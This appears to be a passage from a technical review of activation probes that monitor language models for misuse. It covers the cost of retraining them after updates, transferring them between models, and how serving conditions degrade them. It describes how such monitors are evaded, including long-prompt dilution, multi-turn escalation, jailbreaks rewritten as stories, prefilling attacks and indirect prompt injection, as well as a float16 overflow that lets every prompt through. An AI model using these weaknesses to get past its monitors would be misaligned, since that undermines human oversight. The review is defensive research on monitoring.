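The predictor helps most with an unfamiliar kind of update and least with an unfamiliar model. The evidence about unfamiliar models is weak because the benchmark includes only two models. If the operator could recheck only 30% of the probes, the predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a lookup table or random selection.

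These predictions cover only ranking, so they don't indicate whether the false-positive rate will change. Duan recommends using the predictor to set priorities, not to replace measurement.

One run of the stored benign prompts through an updated model yields activations at every layer, and the operator can score all the probes on them within seconds, so checking every false-positive rate after every update is practical. Predicting which probes the update has affected therefore saves little time on this check, even when there are many probes. Prediction is more useful for choosing which probes to test when the tests need labels or people.

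### How large the burden is

Developers and researchers who discuss retraining usually call it easy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes probes as easy to retrain with better data and easy to make stricter or more lenient during deployment, and separate classifier models as slower to adjust. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says that small classifiers on activations take few resources to retrain and are easy to place on top of a changing base model. Neither remark is a measurement, and Google DeepMind's is about retraining with new data rather than for a new model version.

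The arithmetic supports them on computing. In an example with invented figures, an operator has three models of 70 billion parameters, updates each four times a year, and runs a probe on each model for each of eight categories of harm. That makes 12 model updates and 96 probe updates a year. After each model update, the operator retrains that model's eight probes on 10,000 stored prompts of 500 tokens, sets thresholds on 1,000 benign prompts, collects 500 new responses per probe, and has people attack each new probe for ten hours.

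| Task | Amount per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run benign prompts to set thresholds | 12,000 prompts | under 1 accelerator-hour |
| Run labelled prompts to retrain | 960,000 prompts | about 47 accelerator-hours |
| Check one in ten machine-labelled responses, at a minute each | 4,800 responses | 80 staff hours |
| Red-team the new probes | 96 probes | 960 staff hours |

The computing estimate assumes two operations per parameter per token and an accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Fitting the probes adds little computation. Two days on one accelerator is trivial for a company that serves three such models, but the staff time comes to more than half a working year.

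The total staff time depends almost entirely on the red-teaming. If one ten-hour session per model update could cover all eight probes, the total would fall from 1,040 hours to 200. A developer would need to do some of that work even without probes, because it has to test the safety of a new model. Automation may reduce the hours further. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google used in deploying misuse probes for Gemini, report early success with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs. They used it to search for better probe designs and to automate red-teaming that adapts to the probe.

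More elaborate detectors take more training to rebuild. Cunningham and colleagues also built detectors by fine-tuning only the model's final layer. These outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size, while linear probes matched a classifier about 2% of the model's size. The final-layer detectors still reuse most of the model's computation, but after an update the operator has to retrain a whole layer rather than fit the few thousand numbers in a linear probe.

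Few public accounts describe what developers do at each release. The clearest statement is from Wu and Wei, who write that a safety team must retrain its probe for every new model and run many experiments to find out how many labels are enough. Shire and Kim cite an account of a different kind of detector, Berlin's *Full-Range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), which recalibrates a security detector at every release so that a chosen threshold keeps the same false-positive rate.

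Premise 3 is therefore too strong. The operator has to test the probe again after an update, but the probe may then need only a new threshold or no change. Premise 4 is weak for a company with a few models and a regular release schedule, because the expensive part is testing, which the company can plan for and partly share with other safety work.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has much more testing to do. In the same illustration, 200 customer adapters would add 1,600 combinations of adapter and probe. Running the benign prompts through all of them would take about ten accelerator-hours, but ten hours of red-teaming for each combination would take 16,000 staff hours, or about nine years of one person's work. Such a company would have to rely on automatic checks for most adapters and reserve manual tests for the few where a check flags a problem or the predicted loss is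 large.

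## Moving a probe to a different model

An operator may replace a model with one that another company trained separately. The two models' activations may then differ in dimension, and even if the dimensions match, an unmodified probe can rank prompts no better than chance. The developer can retrain the probe or, as premise 3 also allows, transfer it. Researchers have tried two main approaches to transfer. One learns a map between the two models' activations. The other describes each input by its position relative to a fixed set of examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. Below, the source model is the one the developer trained the probe on, and the target model is the one the probe has to monitor next.

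### A linear map between two models

Call the source model A and the target model B. The operator runs the same text through both, stores each pair of activations, and fits a matrix *M* and a vector *c* so that

*h*_A ≈ *M h*_B + *c*

The text needs no labels and can be about anything. The two models' activations can have different widths. If A's have 3,072 entries and B's have 4,096, *M* has 3,072 rows and 4,096 columns. This is the realignment from the previous section, applied to two unrelated models.

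Putting the approximation into A's probe gives a probe for B:

*w*_A·*h*_A + *b*_A ≈ *w*_A·(*M h*_B + *c*) + *b*_A

= (*M*ᵀ*w*_A)·*h*_B + (*b*_A + *w*_A·*c*)

The new weights are therefore *w*_B = *M*ᵀ*w*_A, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged, and the new constant is *b*_A + *w*_A·*c*. Like realignment, this adds no computation when the probe runs.

Suppose A's activations have two entries, B's have three, and the fit gives a matrix *M* with rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and *c* = (0.5, −0.5). A's probe has weights (2, 1) and constant −1. The weights for B are

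(2×1 + 1×0, 2×0 + 1×1, 2×2 + 1×(−1)) = (2, 1, 3)

and the constant is −1 + 2×0.5 + 1×(−0.5) = −0.5. For the activation *h*_B = (1, 2, 0.5), the new probe gives 2 + 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5. Mapping the activation first gives the same result: *M h*_B + *c* = (2.5, 1), and A's probe scores this as 5 + 1 − 1 = 5.

Moving a probe from a source model to a target model requires a map fitted in the opposite direction, from target to source. Moving a steering vector, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, requires a map fitted from source to target. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, credit both rules to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025). According to their summary, that paper moved probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between different sizes of model in one family.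 It trained its maps in pairs so that each undid the other, whereas Sadeghi and Becker fit each map separately.

### How much of the probe survives the map

Sadeghi and Becker tested the rule across model families, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of the six ordered pairs of models, they fitted a map on 12,800 neutral texts from WikiText-2 and used 3,200 others to choose the ridge penalty. They then moved two probes, one that separates true from false answers to questions and another that separates positive from negative reviews. Both probes read the last token at a layer slightly before the middle of the network.

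The target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. In all 12 combinations of model pair and property, the moved probe kept 81% to 91% of the amount by which the target probe's AUROC exceeded chance (0.5), giving it an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. Since AUROC changes little near 1, Sadeghi and Becker also calculated the separation between the classes, using the formula from the earlier cloud illustration. The moved probes kept only 65% to 79% of the target probes' separation.

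The maps were less accurate than these results suggest. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test the probes. A probe can still work with a poor map because only error along *w*_A changes its score. For the same reason, a map that reproduces most of an activation can still fail to preserve the direction the probe uses.

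Steering vectors transferred less well, keeping 44% to 93% of their effect and doing worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 combinations. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance, and Sadeghi and Becker call the difference a tendency.

The results show that a linear map can transfer a probe between separately trained models, but neither property tested concerns misuse. The test also used the target model's labels to choose how strongly to regularise the probe. This probably helped only slightly, because similar settings worked best in all three models.

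### Matching layers

Sadeghi and Becker paired layers at about the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead train a small network, MATCHA, to choose the layers. For each layer of the source model, MATCHA assigns a weight to every layer of the target model, computes the weighted sum of their activations, and converts it to the source model's width. The weights can differ from prompt to prompt.

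Sudakov and colleagues trained maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only 1,030 conversations. In a retrieval test of how well the maps recover the source model's activations, MATCHA scored 0.81 to 0.85 on average, depending on the relative sizes of the models. The same network with layers paired by relative depth scored 0.69 to 0.76. MATCHA mapped each layer using a band of neighbouring layers in the other model, and limiting it to a single layer made retrieval worse. They report that a hallucination probe also transferred better with MATCHA than with the other methods they tested.

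Because the map is nonlinear, the operator cannot fold it into the probe's weights and has to run it on each input, with activations from every layer of the target model. This adds only about 0.06 milliseconds per transfer.

### One shared space for many models

Separate maps multiply quickly. Ten models have 90 ordered pairs, and adding an eleventh creates 20 more. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect each model to a single shared space instead:

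1. They run the same text through four source models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) and store the activations halfway through each network. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they stop only at points where a token ends in all four.
2. Each model gets a linear encoder, which leads into the shared space of 3,072 numbers, and a linear decoder, which leads back out. Two small networks that all the models share sit between them.
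3. Training rewards three results: a decoder can restore its own model's activations, it can reconstruct them from another model's, and the same text lands in nearly the same place whichever model read it.
4. They then freeze everything. To add a model, they fit only its own encoder and decoder, on unlabelled text that the source models have also read.

A developer can train a probe in the shared space and apply it to every connected model. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four source models together. They then applied these pooled probes to OLMo-2-7B, which they had added after freezing the space. For comparison, they trained native probes on each source model's own activations. The table gives AUROCs for five of the nine properties and the average over all nine.

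| Property | Pooled probe, source models | Pooled probe, OLMo | Native probes, source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign request | 0.943–0.964 | 0.970 | 0.933–0.980 |
| Toxicity | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.856–0.959 | 0.968 | 0.867–0.938 |
| Emotion | 0.807–0.888 | 0.863 | 0.806–0.884 |
| Bias | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 | 0.950–0.990 |
| Average of nine | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.963 |

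The first row is the task closest to misuse detection, and there the probe worked as well on OLMo as on the models that supplied its training data. Several of the other tasks are too easy to be a good test. For example, the toxic texts are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news articles, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of text.

OLMo's result on bias is much lower than those of the source models. Kim and colleagues do not report native probes for OLMo, so we cannot tell whether the shared space lost the signal or OLMo represents it less clearly. The space may be part of the problem, because OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries and the shared space has only 3,072. The decoder for OLMo restored 73% of the variance in its normalised activations, compared with at least 97% for each of the other four models when added in the same way.

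Kim and colleagues also chose the models for compatibility. Before training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and tested whether it could match 4,096 texts to their counterparts. Each candidate matched either at least 90% of the texts or at most 5%, and they kept only the first group. The average of 0.959 is therefore evidence only about models that pass this test. The test needs no labels, so an operator could run it before attempting a transfer.

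Adding a compatible model to the space takes a moderate amount of text. For OLMo, retrieval reached 99.6% with 10,000 text positions and did not improve much with 100,000. Ten other models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, were added with near-perfect retrieval, but all ten came from the four families already in the space.

An operator who already has a native probe could use the decoder to convert the new model's activations into ones that probe can use. Kim and colleagues tested this approach only with a tool that describes activations in words. A classifier using these descriptions picked the correct topic or behaviour from nine options 95% of the time on the tool's own model and 85% on OLMo.

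### Describing an input by its angles to examples

Relative representations avoid fitting a map between models. Moschella and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and used it to combine parts of separately trained networks. A developer picks a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and runs them through each model. The developer then replaces the model's activation for a new input with a list of its distances to the anchors' activations. The probe takes this list as input, and the list has one number per anchor regardless of the model's width.

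Bakker and Louizos measure distance as the angle between two activations:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|))

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. Rotating all the activations leaves these angles unchanged. Take the earlier toy activation (2, −1, 3) and two anchors whose activations are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The angles are 0.33 and 1.84 radians. If a second model holds the same entries in a different order, the activation becomes (3, 2, −1) and the anchors become (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but the angles are still 0.33 and 1.84. A probe that reads angles therefore gives the same score on both models.

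Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so the method works only to the extent that they arrange the same examples similarly. Inputs with nearby activations in one model must also have nearby activations in the other, at least in the respects that affect the probe's output.

Bakker and Louizos also avoid choosing a layer in their "global" version, which joins the activations from every layer into one long vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angle. Choosing one layer with validation data instead did not give consistently better results.

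With 600 anchors, computing the angles takes about 79 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe at one layer. But 79 million is only about 1% of the multiplications an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process the token.

### Transfer among six models

For their main safety test, Bakker and Louizos used six instruct models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations. Llama Guard 3 labelled every answer safe or unsafe, and the probes learned to predict that label from the activations of the answer's tokens. The 600 training prompts in each dataset were the anchors.

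Each model in turn was the target, and the other five supplied probes. In the next table, "Average source" is the mean result of those five probes. "Selected source" is the result of the probe with the highest average AUROC on the other four source models, a choice that uses no labels from the target. The table also includes two tasks from outside safety: predicting which of two answers to a question is correct, and predicting from the first 128 tokens whether a model's solution to a maths problem will be correct. The maths test used a separate pool of four models.

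| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, average source | Anchored probe, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
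| Correct maths solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

On a single model, replacing activations with angles reduces the probe's performance only slightly and sometimes improves it. Moving the probe to a different model causes almost no loss on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, but a considerable loss on the two safety tasks, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Averaged over the safety tasks, the selected probes keep 85% of the anchored probes' AUROC above chance. Compared with an ordinary probe, which an operator could get by retraining, the transferred probes keep 78% of the AUROC above chance on BeaverTails and 87% on Toxic-chat.

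The model a probe was trained on matters more than its similarity to the new model. Probes moved between models in the same family averaged 0.849 on the safety tasks, compared with 0.808 across families, and similarity in size made no difference. But probes trained on Mistral-7B averaged 0.664 on other models. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral scored 0.829, while one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429, which is worse than chance.

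### From a small model to a large one

Bakker and Louizos also moved probes between three sizes of Llama 3. The task was to predict the correct answer to two-choice MMLU questions. The table gives AUROCs without source selection.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

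The probe trained on the smallest model did far better on the largest model than on the one it was trained on. The 70B model presumably represents the correct answers much more clearly, so even a probe fitted to a weak signal points in a useful direction there. Bakker and Louizos suggest that developers could train the probe with labelled data on a 1B model and deploy it on a 70B one.

That would save compute, but the evidence comes from one task in one model family. The task also favours large models, because they answer more of the questions correctly. Even small models can often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a probe for harmful requests may gain less from a larger target.

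### Where transfer fails

Bakker and Louizos also tested three models from outside the original pool. They chose the source probe before looking at any labels from these target models, then trained a new anchored probe on each one to check how much signal it contained.

| Target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, retrained | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
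| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are imprecise because these models rarely gave unsafe answers. At a rate of 1.5% unsafe answers, a test set of 200 contains about three, and the standard error on GPT-OSS's score of 0.575 is 0.126. Imprecision does not fully explain the low scores, however, because the transferred probes for Gemma and GPT-OSS also scored well below those for the original pool on Toxic-chat, which has several times as many unsafe answers.

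The transferred probe failed most clearly on the maths task, where it scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, close to chance, with a standard error of only 0.005. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787, so the model did represent whether its solution would be correct, but the transferred probe did not detect this. Unlike the source models in that test, GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause but could not separate it from other differences between the models.

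On general-knowledge questions, the transferred probes worked very well on the same model, averaging 0.944. An operator therefore cannot assume that other probes will transfer because a transfer worked on an easy task.

Transfer also fails when the target model is bad at the task. Llama-3.2-3B answered 56% of the two-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the target model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it had a rank correlation of 0.976. Differences in difficulty between the datasets probably inflate this correlation, since easy questions raise both numbers, but the six models also ranked in the same order on both measures on TruthfulQA alone.

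Changing the data along with the model makes the loss larger. A probe trained on BeaverTails and moved to a new model and Toxic-chat scored 0.651, and one moved in the opposite direction scored 0.796. An ordinary probe that stayed on its own model scored only 0.727 on Toxic-chat, so most of the loss in the first case comes from the change in data.

These failures are hard to detect without labels. Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer better between models whose anchors are arranged more similarly. The rank correlation was only 0.146, with an interval that includes zero. Kim and colleagues' retrieval test may be a better screen, but they did not measure probes on the models that failed it. An operator still needs some labelled examples from the target model to confirm that a transferred probe works.

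### Losses at low false-positive rates

Detection also falls further than AUROC when a probe is moved to a different model. At a false-positive rate of 10%, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails answers on their own model, and the selected transferred probes caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, detection fell from 66% to 53%.

Operators usually need a false-positive rate closer to 1%, and Bakker and Louizos do not report detection rates at that level. The bell-curve model gives a rough estimate. For BeaverTails, it converts AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.864 to detection rates of 85% and 61% at a false-positive rate of 10%, close to the measured values. At 1%, it gives 49% and 22%, so the transferred probe would miss more than three-quarters of unsafe answers.

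These figures also assume that the operator has found the right threshold for the target model. The old threshold may not carry over, because the typical size and spread of the angles differ between models. Bakker and Louizos found that this difference hurt the performance of a small neural-network probe. Its average AUROC on BeaverTails was 0.577 when it standardised its inputs with the source model's means and standard deviations, and 0.765 when it used values computed from the target's anchors. Switching to the target's values made little difference to the AUROC of linear probes, but the operator would still have to reset *T* on benign prompts, as after an update.

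### Anchored probes after updates

An operator could also use anchored probes on a single model, hoping they survive its updates better. Bakker and Louizos tested this with Duan's refusal-compliance task on two Qwen2.5 models. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, using LoRA or QLoRA adapters and 256 or 512 examples. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses across these four kinds of adapter.

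| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers combined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

The combined version lost much less than the ordinary probes. The angles alone cannot explain this, because on the 7B model the single-layer anchored probes did worse than the ordinary ones. Combining layers probably accounts for much of the benefit. An operator might therefore get some of the protection from an ordinary probe on the same six layers, without anchors, but Bakker and Louizos did not test one after these updates.

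The combined probes worked with the anchors' original activations, stored before the update. Rerunning the anchors through the updated model did not consistently improve the results and sometimes increased the loss. The operator therefore does not need to refit anything, although the false-positive rate at the old threshold was not tested here either.

### What each method needs

None of these methods needs labels from the target model to move the probe. They differ in how much text the operator has to run through the models and what they have to fit.

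| Method | Text run through the models | Fitted for a new target | Target activations read in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map (Sadeghi and Becker) | 16,000 neutral texts | one matrix and offset per source model | one layer |
| Layer-matching network (Sudakov and colleagues) | about 1,000 conversations | one small network per source model | all layers |
| Shared space (Kim and colleagues) | 10,000 to 100,000 text positions | one encoder and decoder | one layer |
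| Relative representations (Bakker and Louizos) | 300 to 600 anchors | nothing | all layers |
| Retraining, for comparison | the labelled training set | a new probe | one layer |

Retraining is still the better choice for most operators with a labelled dataset, because the old labels for prompts remain valid. In Bakker and Louizos's safety test, the labels depend on the model's answers, but they came from Llama Guard, so an operator could run it on a new model's answers to get new labels. A newly trained ordinary probe would then reach 0.965 on BeaverTails instead of 0.864.

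Transfer is more useful when a probe's developer cannot or does not want to share the labelled data. For example, a developer might train a probe on confidential records or dangerous requests, then give the probe to a company that runs a different model. Bakker and Louizos describe a similar case, in which an operator applies the probe to private data without revealing either the data or the model. Their method requires the developer to hand over the anchor texts, which came from the training set in their experiments. A linear map needs only neutral text, but someone has to run that text through both models. Transfer could also protect a new model while its operator collects labels to train a probe on that model.

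Every method in the table needs the target model's activations. Fitting a map requires them, and so does computing an angle to an anchor, which is done at set-up and for each input in service. Transfer can remove the need for labels, but all of these methods still require white-box access, so premise 5 applies to them.

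## Serving conditions that change what a probe sees

A probe's scores can change even when the model's weights don't. The same input produces slightly different activations on different hardware or software, but these rounding differences rarely change how a probe classifies a prompt. Changes to the input, such as a much longer prompt or a new chat template, can make a probe miss almost every attack.

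### Rounding differences

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), often add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Batch size varies with demand, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times. Activations also depend on numerical precision. Float32 uses 32 bits per number, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of values than float16 but keeps fewer digits, so its rounding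 errors are about eight times as large.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how much this affects probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes, each at one precision and a batch size of 4, and tested them at other precisions and at batch sizes up to 16. Some probes read the last token of the prompt, and others read the 5th, 10th or 20th token of the model's answer. The table compares the probes' verdicts on the same examples in two runs with different settings. The last two columns separate examples by whether the model's answers matched in the two runs, although a probe on the last prompt token reads the same text either way.

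| Token the probe reads | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when both runs produced the same text | Verdicts that changed when the text differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.04 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th answer token | 0.18 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th answer token | 0.23 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th answer token | 0.31 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

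The change in accuracy understates the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because verdicts that become right offset those that become wrong. If 15 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 15 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 30 verdicts have changed. The probe's ranking of inputs barely changed, with AUROC moving by at most 0.0005. The changed verdicts favoured neither class, so they did not systematically raise or lower the false-positive rate.

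During generation, most changes in what a probe sees come from changes in the text. A model picks each token from over 100,000 candidates, and a tiny rounding error can decide between two nearly tied ones. The answer then continues differently, and the probe reads different words. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first token of 2.1% of answers and the 20th token of 25%. In float32, it changed no answers or probe verdicts.

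Operators can therefore largely ignore rounding when a probe reads prompts. When it reads answers, they can use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, or at least measure how often verdicts change. These results come from film reviews and text-message spam, not misuse. Khatri notes that safety probes with strict thresholds and harder examples are likely to be more sensitive. Commercial services also use much larger batches.

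Running Gemma-3-4B in float16 broke the probes completely, because the model's activations exceed 65,504, the largest value float16 can store. At three of the four layers that Khatri recorded, every activation became "not a number", the marker for an invalid result. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, a comparison such as *s* ≥ *T* is false when *s* is not a number, so the probe would let every prompt through unless the software checks for this value.

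### A probe that failed to reproduce

Reusing a saved probe has also produced a much larger discrepancy, although the evidence is now in doubt. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) built probes against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues instead of refusing. The probe reads the first five tokens the model generates, and the software stops the answer if the probe flags them.

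The paper first reported that the probe for Mistral-7B stopped 82% of 40 attacks. When Mitra later loaded the saved weights under what the paper calls current library versions, the probe stopped only 12%, while a refit probe stopped 80%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the saved probe stopped 92% instead of the reported 82%, and a refit probe stopped 82%. The saved probes for the other five models came within two percentage points of their reported results.

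Mitra attributes the discrepancy to changes in software libraries but did not find the mechanism. The paper is also inconsistent about which libraries changed. One appendix lists version 5.5.4 of Transformers, a library for running language models, as current, while another lists 5.5.4 as the original version and 5.7.0 as the current one.

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain why the saved Mistral probe did not reproduce. A probe refit at the same layer, layer 11, pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine of 0.21 to the saved weights, compared with 1.00 for the five models that did reproduce. The refit probe that stopped 80% of attacks read layer 1, so its success does not show that layer 11 still worked.

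In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the paper, explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results, including those for this probe, unsupported. The fall from 82% to 12% therefore cannot show how much damage a library update does. A coding error, a change in prompt formatting or the wrong weights file could also have caused it. Comparing new activations with stored ones for a few prompts from the original run would have shown whether the model's activations had changed.

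### Prompts much longer than the training data

The evidence on changes in input is stronger. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, with fewer than 10,000 tokens in each attack. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

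The next table also includes three Gemini models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge the text without access to activations. Each probe's threshold comes from a separate set of short prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
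| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
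| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading text | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% |

The averaging probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones, because 100 harmful tokens barely affect an average over 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but a long prompt can still dilute the harmful ones. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens carry 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

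Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution. The MultiMax probe has several scoring units, or heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. It missed almost no long attacks, but it flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts. A longer text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the risk is about 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

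The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger it. It missed 3% of long attacks, compared with 88% for the ordinary attention probe, and flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. The AlphaEvolve search produced a probe with a similar overall error, and they could not determine which was better.

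Training on long prompts also works. It cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer who has to retrain after each update pays that extra cost every time, so a design that works on long prompts after training on short ones is cheaper to build and maintain.

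### Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks

The designs that work on long prompts still perform poorly on multi-turn conversations in which an attacker starts with innocent questions and becomes malicious over several messages. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of these attacks, about three times its miss rate on short single prompts. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged three-quarters of the benign conversations about cybersecurity. The training data included synthetic multi-turn conversations, so lack of exposure cannot fully explain these results.

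Deliberately reworded attacks are even harder for probes to detect. The rolling attention probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while the averaging probe missed 70.5%. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, the rolling probe missed 42%, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when it read the text. The study's error bars are wide, so small differences between detectors mean little.

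Google used these findings when it deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, which suggests that a large developer considers probes practical. The error rates above were measured on test sets, not in the live service.

### Chat templates, system prompts and tools

A chat template adds markers around each message to show who is speaking, and a system prompt adds the operator's instructions before the conversation. The model processes these added tokens along with the user's words. Shire and Kim's results cannot isolate the effect of a template because the template and the weights changed together.

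Agents, models that call tools such as email or a web browser, provide more direct evidence. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models to detect these instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications.

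Probes trained the usual way, with all harmless examples taken from other moments in attacked conversations, relied heavily on position and formatting. At the default threshold, they flagged a median of 80% of harmless cases from the same point in a conversation without an attack, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. A classifier that used only message counts, text lengths and other position data, with no model activations, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the standard test. An operator could therefore trigger false alarms just by adding a step to a workflow or changing how a tool formats its output.

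Kale and Vishwanath then added matched harmless examples with the same position or formatting as the attacks. This reduced the two false-alarm rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of successful attacks in those applications and 82% in new ones. All their runs used the same system prompt, so the results do not show what happens when an operator changes it.

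The format of the prompt can also matter. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, trained a probe to predict when a web agent would invent an action that the page did not offer. Pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction corrected 85% of these errors, but was much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. This is evidence that the direction depends on the format, though the result concerns steering a model rather than detecting misuse.

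Thresholds can also fail on new tasks within the same agent environment. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10% per task, but the rates for two monitors were 18.7% and 20.0% on the test tasks. Longer tasks also give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If errors are independent, a probe with a false-positive rate of 5% per step will raise at least one in 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. An operator who moves a probe from single prompts to agents therefore has to set the threshold for whole tasks.

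### Which changes also affect text-based guards

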